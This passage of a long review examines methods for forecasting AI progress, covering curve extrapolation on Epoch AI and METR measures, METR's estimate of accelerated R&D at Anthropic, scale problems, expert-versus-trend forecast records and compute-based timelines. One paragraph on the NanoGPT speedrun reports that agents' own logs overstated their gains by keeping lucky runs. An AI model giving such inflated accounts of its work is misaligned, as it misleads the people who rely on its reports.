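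In April 2026 Epoch AI tested extrapolation on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes that it built in much the same way as ECI. One index combines mathematics tests, from competition problems to the research-level FrontierMath, and the other uses only WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with the score y as a function of t, the number of years since the first model.

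| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines, for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group |
| Line with a possible bend | Two joined lines, if the data justify a bend | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Speeds up |
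| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Speeds up by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

The time-horizon series is in logarithms, so a straight line means the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means it grows double-exponentially.

The researchers moved the cut-off forward one model at a time, starting from June 2024 for ECI, and judged the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. They prepared the data in four ways, because frequent small releases can make progress look faster than it is. The main conclusions were the same all four ways.

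On ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index, splitting the trend between reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single trend line did best, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a change.

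A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have used the winning rule, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September, and nobody knew beforehand that such models would follow a steeper line. The test therefore shows that the rule describes the break well after the fact, but not that extrapolation would have predicted it. The three measures that sped up also consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, which are easy to use for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

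Even the date of the break is uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The ECI date is five months before o1-preview's release, so either the estimate is a few months off or something besides reasoning models also contributed.

### Why close fits give different long-range forecasts

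Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate because several accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the reasoning split. To test the ranking, the researchers removed one model (or one block of days) at a time and checked whether a different curve forecast best. They counted a rival curve among the best if it came first in at least 5% of these trials.

The curves are hard to separate because they can all fit the same few data points. For example, if a capability score is 100, 110 and 125 in three successive years, each of the four curves below passes exactly through all three points.

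| Curve | Six months later | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line that bends at the second point | 132.5 | 140 | 170 |
| Quadratic | 134.4 | 145 | 200 |
| Exponential | 135.1 | 147.5 | 232 |
| Hyperbolic | 135.7 | 150 | 350 |

Six months after the last data point, the forecasts differ by about 3 points. That is less than the uncertainty in a single real score. For example, Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. After three years the forecasts differ by 180 points, and a year later the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite.

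Testing curves on forecasts six months ahead cannot identify the right curve for a forecast of several years. In the cost records, errors grew with the forecast horizon even when the model of progress was right. A long-range forecast of AI capability has that error too, plus the error from choosing the wrong curve.

### METR's time-horizon trend as a live forecast

METR's trend allows a different kind of test because its researchers published it before the later models existed. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted that growth seemed faster from 2024, with a doubling roughly every four months, but that rate was based on very few models.

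The best model in the paper was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with a horizon of about one hour. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later, so the seven-month doubling time gives a forecast horizon of 2^(9/7) = 2.4 hours and the four-month doubling time gives 2^(9/4) = 4.8 hours. The table also includes Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast, seven-month doubling | Forecast, four-month doubling | METR's estimate |
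|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours |

The exact match for Opus 4.5 is partly luck, because METR's interval for that model ran from under 2 hours to over 20 and included both forecasts. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the seven-month forecast, because even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above that forecast. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 3.2 months. The forecast that used all the data from 2019 did worse than one that used only the latest two years, whereas Farmer and Lafond found that longer records improved forecasts of costs.

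The choice of success rate also affects the trend. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that the horizon at 80% success is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Previously, 80% horizons had been four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 10 to 15 minutes. On those figures, the 80% horizon doubled every four to five months, more slowly than the 50% horizon.

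Judgement calls in the measurement matter less for the trend. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that different conventions for timing people could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, timing engineers at leading AI companies would shorten every horizon, because they would finish the tasks faster than the professionals METR timed. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 1.25 equals only about five weeks of progress.

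The larger problem is that the suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the original seven-month trend, the best model would have reached the suite's 16-hour limit in June 2027, over a year after METR began to warn about that limit. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 40 hours, though the longest task in the suite took a person 30 hours. Until the November update, any estimate in this range depended heavily on extrapolation beyond the suite's tasks.

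Some analysts fill the gap by converting ECI scores into time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such conversions with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. For September 2026, the conversion gives the best model a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's internal figure is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9 minutes, so the converted horizon is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. When Naam compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

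Critics have replied that ECI may be a poor basis for the conversion, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. These objections could narrow the gap, but to close it they would have to account for a factor of more than 30. Other evidence also suggests that automatically graded tests overstate how useful models are. In March 2026 METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes from recent AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. A time-horizon trend may therefore forecast the next time-horizon result well but poorly forecast how much real work a model can do.

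### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

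The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of ECI, which includes unreleased models. AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

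METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind these judgements. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR's staff disagreed about some of it. The 1.9 figure comes from a published chart, but a reader who accepts the 80% figure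 is relying mostly on METR's judgement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models on that chart, taken alone, could fit a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, and adding the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, which fitted the data well and put progress after the jump at 1.63 times its earlier speed.

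The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump happens once, while a steeper slope adds more progress every year. METR's trend rises about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. At 1.63 times the earlier rate, the score would rise about 25 points a year. Most of the acceleration therefore remains under dprkay's reading, and the two forecasts would be about 8 points apart after two years.

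### One speed-up for each company

Another objection accepts the acceleration but disputes its cause. nostalgebraist attributes it to Anthropic's later shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, and points out that the rate of improvement in the industry's best scores did not double twice. OpenAI took the lead after its own speed-up, so its trend became the industry's trend. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, and it took the lead once it had sped up too.

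The estimates from Epoch AI and METR allow a rough check because Epoch AI's 90% acceleration dates from April 2024, almost exactly when METR's baseline period begins. Multiplying 1.9 by METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 suggests that the industry's best models now improve about 2.7 times as fast as they did before 2024. Two full doublings would have given a factor of 4, and a single doubling that reached each company at a different time would have given not much more than 2. The result falls between the two, and the calculation mixes two versions of the index, so it doesn't show which account is right.

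Another way to test METR's explanation is to ask how much AI would have to help researchers for progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supposes that training compute and better algorithms each contribute one unit of growth in effective compute a year. If training compute keeps its old pace, doubling the total from two units to four requires algorithms to contribute three, so algorithmic progress has to triple. If algorithms started with a larger share, their progress would need to speed up somewhat less.

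In the second step, Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute keeps its old pace, tripling progress requires nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold speed-up. Self-reports are weak evidence, and the model could be wrong about how far labour can replace experiments. If experiments mattered more than Cotra assumes, the same acceleration would require AI to help researchers even more.

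OpenAI's data seem to count against such a large effect. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) notes that OpenAI researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July and produced far more code, but that the number of experiments per researcher had levelled off. If Anthropic's researchers are ten times as productive, one would expect something similar at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good. But a limited supply of chips could hold the number of experiments steady while AI helps researchers choose and design better ones, so the count alone doesn't show whether they have become more productive. OpenAI's pretraining loss, at least, has fallen much faster since early 2026.

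If a change in training methods caused Anthropic's speed-up, its scores should keep rising along the new straight line, or rise more slowly as the method's gains run out. If AI assistance caused it, the trend should keep getting steeper as the models improve. One year of data after the break is too little to show which is happening.

### The scale problem

These comparisons all assume that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Capability, unlike length, has no natural unit, so a forecaster can make the same history look steady or explosive by choosing a different scale.

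Extending a straight line through METR's time horizon gives very different forecasts depending on whether the scale is hours or doublings, though neither scale is wrong. The time horizon rose by about 7 hours from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, more than it rose from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. The 7-hour rise was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

ECI depends on the S-shaped function it uses to convert capability into an expected score. Suppose a model's score on one test rises from 50% to 88% in the first year and from 88% to 98% in the second. Under ECI's function the two gains are almost equal (1.99 and 1.90 units if the slope is 1), so progress looks steady. Under another common function, based on the bell curve, the second gain is 25% smaller than the first, so progress appears to slow. Using many benchmarks reduces the effect of any one score, but the index still assumes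 that every benchmark follows the same shape.

The benchmarks also change as models improve. Test designers want questions that separate the best current systems, so they replace easy tests with harder ones, and developers then train on similar tasks. dprkay suggests that this may tend to produce straight lines on ECI and AECI whatever the true pace of progress.

Two measures in the same unit can grow at different rates. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks to measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning first. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, meaning it could answer half of the questions that take people that long, and that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's time horizon, measured on models that may reason and use tools, grew much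 faster over the same years. To forecast when AI will handle tasks of a given length, a forecaster has to decide which of these abilities the tasks need.

Some findings hold whichever scale is used. Any sensible scale ranks the models in the same order, so the number of months by which one developer trails another stays about the same. A smooth change of scale can gradually bend a straight line, but it can't create a sudden change in slope, so the evidence that something changed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025 is stronger than the claim that progress became exactly twice as fast. A sudden change in slope could still come from the tests, if designers switched to a new kind of task at about the same time.

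### Measuring capability in dollars

One response to the scale problem is to use a unit with a meaning outside AI, as time horizons do with human working time. But time horizons have two other weaknesses. Each task is scored only as a pass or a fail, which discards information about partial success, and the method does not fix a model's computing budget. The second weakness grows as models improve, because an agent may still be making progress when its computing has cost as much as a human's wages.

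To address both problems, METR has proposed an expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would improve something by the same amount. The agent would achieve more with a smaller budget, and the person would achieve more with a larger one. The table gives an invented example in which an agent and a human engineer try to make a program faster, and the engineer's work costs $2,500 for each 1% gain.

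| Budget | Agent's gain | Human's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 1.4% | 4.0% |

The expenditure horizon here is $3,000. The agent's gains level off because it quickly exhausts the improvements it can find, so running it twice doesn't double the gain.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Two experienced contributors told METR that a 1% gain takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then gave agents the record program from March 2026, which trained the model in about 86 seconds, and let them spend over $10,000 improving it.

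The agents' own records overstated their progress because training times vary from run to run, and an agent that keeps its best result is partly selecting for luck. When METR tested the final programs again, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR estimated the horizons at no more than about $3,000. At $150 an hour, that would buy 20 hours of human work, similar to the time horizons of spring 2026. The comparison is rough because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and the estimate of human costs is very uncertain.

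These results are compatible with METR's finding about Anthropic, because the expenditure horizon measures agents working alone, while Anthropic's researchers work with agents. A person directing an agent may achieve more than either could alone. METR also expects that its set-up wasted money on unnecessary experiments, although it doubts that a better one would have changed the horizon much.

Forecasters cannot yet extrapolate the new measure. The older models have a horizon of zero, which gives no doubling time, and METR has tested the newer ones on only one problem. Developers may also have trained their models on NanoGPT, in which case the results would overstate how well the models do on new problems.

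The measure also works only while the agent's gains level off sooner than the human's. If agents become more cost-effective than humans at every budget, the two curves will never cross. METR would then drop the comparison and report how much an agent spends to achieve each 1% gain.

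## Extrapolation compared with expert judgement and other methods

Alternatives to trend extrapolation include asking experts, modelling what drives progress, and writing scenarios. Few studies have compared the accuracy of these methods, and most published forecasts have never been tested.

### How seldom forecasts are tested

Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched for articles from 1990 to 2022 that extrapolated the progress of a technology. They found 5,498 and cut these to 327 by reading titles and abstracts. Only 25 of those, about one in thirteen, described their methods and data and checked their forecasts on held-out data. Some of the others were excluded for not describing their methods or data, so the share that did not check their forecasts this way is unknown.

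The 25 articles applied methods 72 times in all.

| Family | Share of uses | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Growth curves | 39% | Fits a set shape, such as an exponential, an experience curve like Wright's law, or an S-curve |
| Machine learning | 26% | Learns a pattern from the data; nearly half of these uses are ordinary linear regression |
| Time-series models | 25% | Projects a series from its own past values, as Farmer and Lafond's random walk does |
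| Other | 10% | Mostly equations in which a product and its components affect each other's progress |

S-curves are the most common growth curves. The logistic curve is one example:

performance = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

L is the ceiling, t is time, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. In the early years the formula is almost equal to (L/a)·e^(bt), so a forecaster can estimate the ratio L/a from early data but not the ceiling. Suppose one technology has L = 100 and a = 100, another has L = 1,000 and a = 1,000, and both start by doubling every year. After three years they are at 7.4 and 7.9, and measurement error could easily hide the difference. After ten years they are at 91 and 506. A forecaster who uses an S-curve early has to get the ceiling from another source, such as physics or expert opinion.

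The hold-out tests are often easy or small. One team fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the counts up to 2018. All the actual counts fell within the forecast ranges, but forecasting four years ahead from 44 years of data is a very easy test. Another team compared three methods of forecasting the efficiency of organic LEDs, using four yearly values to fit them and four to test them. Eight of the 25 articles forecast numbers of patents or publications instead of performance. In several others, the method that performed best was one the researchers had invented. Tsai and colleagues want more evidence before they prefer the newer machine-learning hybrids to older methods.

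### Old technology forecasts, scored by method

A second kind of study collects old forecasts and checks what happened. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) does this for about 300 forecasts. It counts a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

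Of nine attributes, such as the field and the type of publication, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Experts most often predicted events that happened at some point, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Their employer, The Tauri Group, later extended the work to 1,055 verified forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

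Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned the study and chose the documents. Sixteen of them, published between 1964 and 2000, yielded 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. The statistical analysis used 423 of these forecasts. The table leaves out two methods with eight forecasts or fewer.

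| Method | Forecasts | Successful | Event happened at all | Average timing error, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

Quantitative trends did better than expert opinion and scenarios by more than chance would explain, but their lead over models could be due to chance. Only a third of the events that experts forecast ever happened, which contradicts the idea that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. The events that did happen occurred on average about six years earlier than the experts had forecast.

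The comparison is weaker than it looks because the forecasts for each method come from only a few documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from one report that the RAND Corporation published in 1964. The quantitative trends come from three documents with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, so success rates varied more among documents using the same method than between methods. The methods were also applied to different subjects. One of the three trend documents extended records of urban population, while the RAND panel was asked about subjects such as general immunisation against bacteria and viruses. Nobody can tell from these data how much of the 49% is due to the method and how much to the question.

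Mullins also compared each method with random guessing, which the study calculated would succeed 21% of the time, and reported that every method did better. The test does not support this for experts, who scored 17%. The test checked only whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, so a method could pass without being better. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds neither study's guessing baseline convincing. It also notes that few old forecasts came with a probability or a simple baseline for comparison, such as an extended trend line.

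The winning method succeeded only 49% of the time, but the rule is hard to satisfy when progress is erratic. It allows an error of three years either way, while one standard deviation in the earlier ten-year forecast for AI chips, made with Farmer and Lafond's formula, was a little over four years of progress. Even if every assumption behind that forecast were right, the price would reach the predicted level within the window only about half the time.

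The effect of the time horizon is also unsettled. In the 2018 study, 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded, compared with 33% of those for 11 to 20 years and 37% of longer ones. The 30% rule partly explains why the rate did not fall, because the window it allows widens with the horizon, from six years for a ten-year forecast to 18 years for a 30-year one. But the earlier study used the same rule and its long forecasts did much worse, so the choice of documents and subjects probably matters as well.

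### What counts as a correct forecast

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favourable result for expert judgement. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with between four and ten of them rating each one. The average rating was 0.76. A 2025 update for the NATO Defense College gives the accuracy as 76% or better.

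This figure is not comparable to the 14% that Fye's team found for long forecasts, because the scoring rules differ. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if a working system existed anywhere in the world in 2020 or earlier. If a 1996 article predicted a guided mortar round for 2020 and the round appeared in 2005, the prediction would score 1 under their rule but fail under the 30% rule, which would accept only dates from about 2013 to 2027. They also dropped the original writers' caveats and did not count technologies the writers had failed to foresee. A writer who predicted only things that were nearly ready would score very well.

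The difference between fields is more useful for AI. Statements about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and statements about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found a similar split in a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with under half in every other field. Albright attributes this to computers already improving and getting cheaper at a steady pace in 1967. If this is right, the experts did well in computing because they were in effect extending a trend.

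### Experts and models on energy costs

The cleanest way to compare experts with models is to have both forecast the same quantity for the same date. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) does this for six energy technologies: nuclear power, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar panels and two kinds of electrolyser, which make hydrogen from water. The expert forecasts come from interviews held at various dates from 2007, which recorded a range of likely costs. The model forecasts start from the same years and use four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, each fitted only to the data available at the time. The paper compares all the forecasts, which looked at most ten years ahead, with actual costs in 2019.

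The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. In the team's further forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', so overconfidence seems to explain much of the experts' error. Researchers who use a range from an expert panel might reasonably widen it.

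The median forecasts of 2019 costs from both experts and models were too high for five of the six technologies. The researchers suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which a model fitted to earlier years cannot account for. Experts are supposed to notice such changes, but they underestimated them too.

Six technologies from one sector are a small sample, and their costs probably moved together, so they provide fewer than six independent tests. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an institute that took part in the study, adds that some expert ranges contained the actual cost. The team does not claim that models will outperform experts in most cases.

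### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters' judgement has been tested on AI benchmarks, though over short horizons. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist in Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best benchmark scores a year later. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The actual scores in mid-2022 were 50.3% and 67.5%.

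Extrapolation did even worse on MATH. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who built the benchmark, extended the slow rise of scores with model size and estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. In 2022, Google's Minerva passed 50% with 540 billion parameters, fewer by a factor of more than 10^23. Google had trained it on mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and picked the most common of many answers. The estimate was based on model size alone, so it left out the effect of these changes.

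Minerva appeared as the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) was starting its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2025 FRI scored the questions that had come due. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

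| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress than occurred on all four, and the experts came closer each time. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad result was 2035, ten years too late, and the experts' was 2030, five years too late. The tournament also asked about the cost of the largest training run by 2024. The superforecasters' median was in the tens of millions of dollars, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Altman's figure may cover more than the final run, so the size of that error is less certain.

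Across all the questions that had come due, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Open Philanthropy notes that superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about events one to six months away. Reluctance to predict change helps on such questions, but it hurts accuracy over three years in a field that is growing several-fold a year. Both groups overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen, so neither was pessimistic about technology in general.

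One-year forecasts have been more accurate. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked several hundred people to predict benchmark scores at the end of that year. Their median forecasts were fairly accurate, some too high and others too low, but the leading AI companies' revenue was nearly twice what they expected. Trends have less time to change in one year, and by 2025 forecasters had seen several surprises.

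FRI's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in 2025 and surveys more than 300 specialists in computer science, industry, economics and policy every month. In early results, they expected slower change than the heads of the leading AI companies did. Most questions concern 2027, 2030 or 2040, so the panel's long-range accuracy will not be known for years.

### When judgement should beat a trend

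Expert judgement has an advantage over extrapolation where there is no past data. Experts are often the only source of forecasts for a new technology. Extrapolation could not have predicted the date of the first Olympiad gold medal, for example, because there was no earlier series to extend. The experts in FRI's tournament did poorly on that question, but their forecasts were closer than those of people who did not know the field.

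Experts should also beat a trend when they know of a change that is not yet in the data. NVIDIA announced its Blackwell chips in March 2024. A forecaster who extended the slow price-performance trend that summer would have missed the jump that followed, but anyone who had read the announcement had good reason to expect one. The announcement was useful because it included a specific product, a stated speed and an approximate date.

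A known constraint is a less reliable reason to depart from a trend, because engineers or suppliers may find a way around it. Gambhir (2021), an energy technology researcher, lists material shortages and efficiency limits among the things that could stop costs from falling. Solar panels became slightly more expensive in early 2021 during a polysilicon shortage, and Gambhir told Quartz that prices might hit a floor. By 2024 panels were cheaper than ever. The limit on number formats for AI chips is firmer, because no number can have less than one bit.

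Experts also have reasons unrelated to the evidence to adjust their forecasts. Gambhir said in the same interview that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. The financial analysts whose early forecasts of AI investment in 2026 were far too low may have been similarly cautious. Letting experts revise a quantitative forecast can also make it less accurate, as happened in a 1983 experiment by Carbone and colleagues that Mullins cites.

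Experts may forecast better if they are asked about something they know better than future costs. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be customized for each site. They then used the records of comparable technologies to convert the answers into a rate of cost decline. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. The equivalent for an AI chip would be to ask engineers which part of the design limits its speed and estimate the rate of improvement from past data.

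Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizons combined a trend with judgement more directly. It was somewhat above the long-run trend. That adjustment was in the right direction but much too small.

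## AI timelines built on hardware trends

Most hardware-based forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability come down to one division:

years to arrival = (log₁₀ of compute required − log₁₀ of compute now) / yearly growth in powers of ten

A forecaster can find the compute in use now and its growth rate in records, but has to guess the compute a future system will require, because nobody has built it yet. Both amounts of compute must be in the same unit, usually effective compute.

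Suppose an AI ability needs 10^32 effective operations of training compute. xAI used about 5 × 10^26, or 10^26.7, to train Grok 4, which leaves a gap of 5.3 powers of ten. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 powers of ten, and the gap closes in 4.5 years.

| Case | Compute required | Powers of ten per year | Wait |
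|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10^32 | 1.18 | 4.5 years |
| Requirement 1,000 times lower | 10^29 | 1.18 | 2.0 years |
| Requirement 1,000 times higher | 10^35 | 1.18 | 7.0 years |
| Growth halves | 10^32 | 0.59 | 9.0 years |
| Growth halves, requirement 1,000 times higher | 10^35 | 0.59 | 14 years |

At this pace, a thousandfold error in the estimated compute requirement moves the date by 2.5 years, whether the target is five years away or fifty. Halving the growth rate doubles the wait, so it adds more years when the target is distant. Errors in the requirement also move the date further when growth is slow. If a forecaster counts only falling hardware prices, which increase compute per dollar by 40% a year, a thousandfold error moves the date by about 20 years.

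### Brain-equivalent hardware

The oldest method takes the speed of the human brain as the computing speed AI requires and projects when a computer that fast will be affordable. In the book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to match it by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Moravec's 1998 paper raised the estimate to 10^14. He estimated that a computer would need about 10^9 instructions per second to do the work of the retina, and multiplied that by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. The paper predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

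Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10^16 calculations per second, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected $1,000 to buy that speed by about 2023 and AI to reach human level by 2029.

Gaming card prices give a rough check on the price forecasts, although they leave out the rest of the computer. By 2014, $1,000 of NVIDIA's GTX 970s had a peak of about 10^13 FP32 operations per second, 16 years before Moravec's first date. Moravec's second forecast was about right. The RTX 4090 of 2022 cost $1,599 and provided 5 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000 in FP32 and 4 × 10^14 in an 8-bit format. Kurzweil's price forecast of 10^16 was too fast, since the same card provided 190 times less in FP32 and 24 times less in 8 bits. At 45% growth a year, those gaps equal about 14 years of progress in FP32 and 9 in 8 bits.

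The assumption that AI would reach human ability once hardware matched the brain's speed was a bigger problem. Gaming computers have matched Moravec's first estimate of that speed for 12 years, and Japan's K computer passed Kurzweil's in 2011, but human-level AI did not follow. These estimates cover the computation needed to run a mind that has already learned, and leave out the computation needed for learning. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, can write 50 tokens a second with about 4 × 10^12 operations per second, less than half of Moravec's lowest figure, but its pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A desktop computer running at 10^13 operations per second would have needed about 10,000 years for that.

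Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 could still come true, and it is close to many current forecasts. Even if it does, the price trend he based it on will have been wrong.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on the compute needed to train a mind, where earlier forecasts had used the compute needed to run one. The report forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra made six guesses at the training compute required, based on biology and the size of the brain, gave each a weight, and estimated when a developer could afford that much compute.

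| Anchor | What it assumes training will need | Median operations, with 2020 methods | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to adulthood, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks that last seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 3 years |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years |
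| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks that last hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years |
| Long horizon | The same, with tasks that last weeks to years | 10^38 | 2 years |
| Evolution | The computation of all animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10^41 | 2 years |

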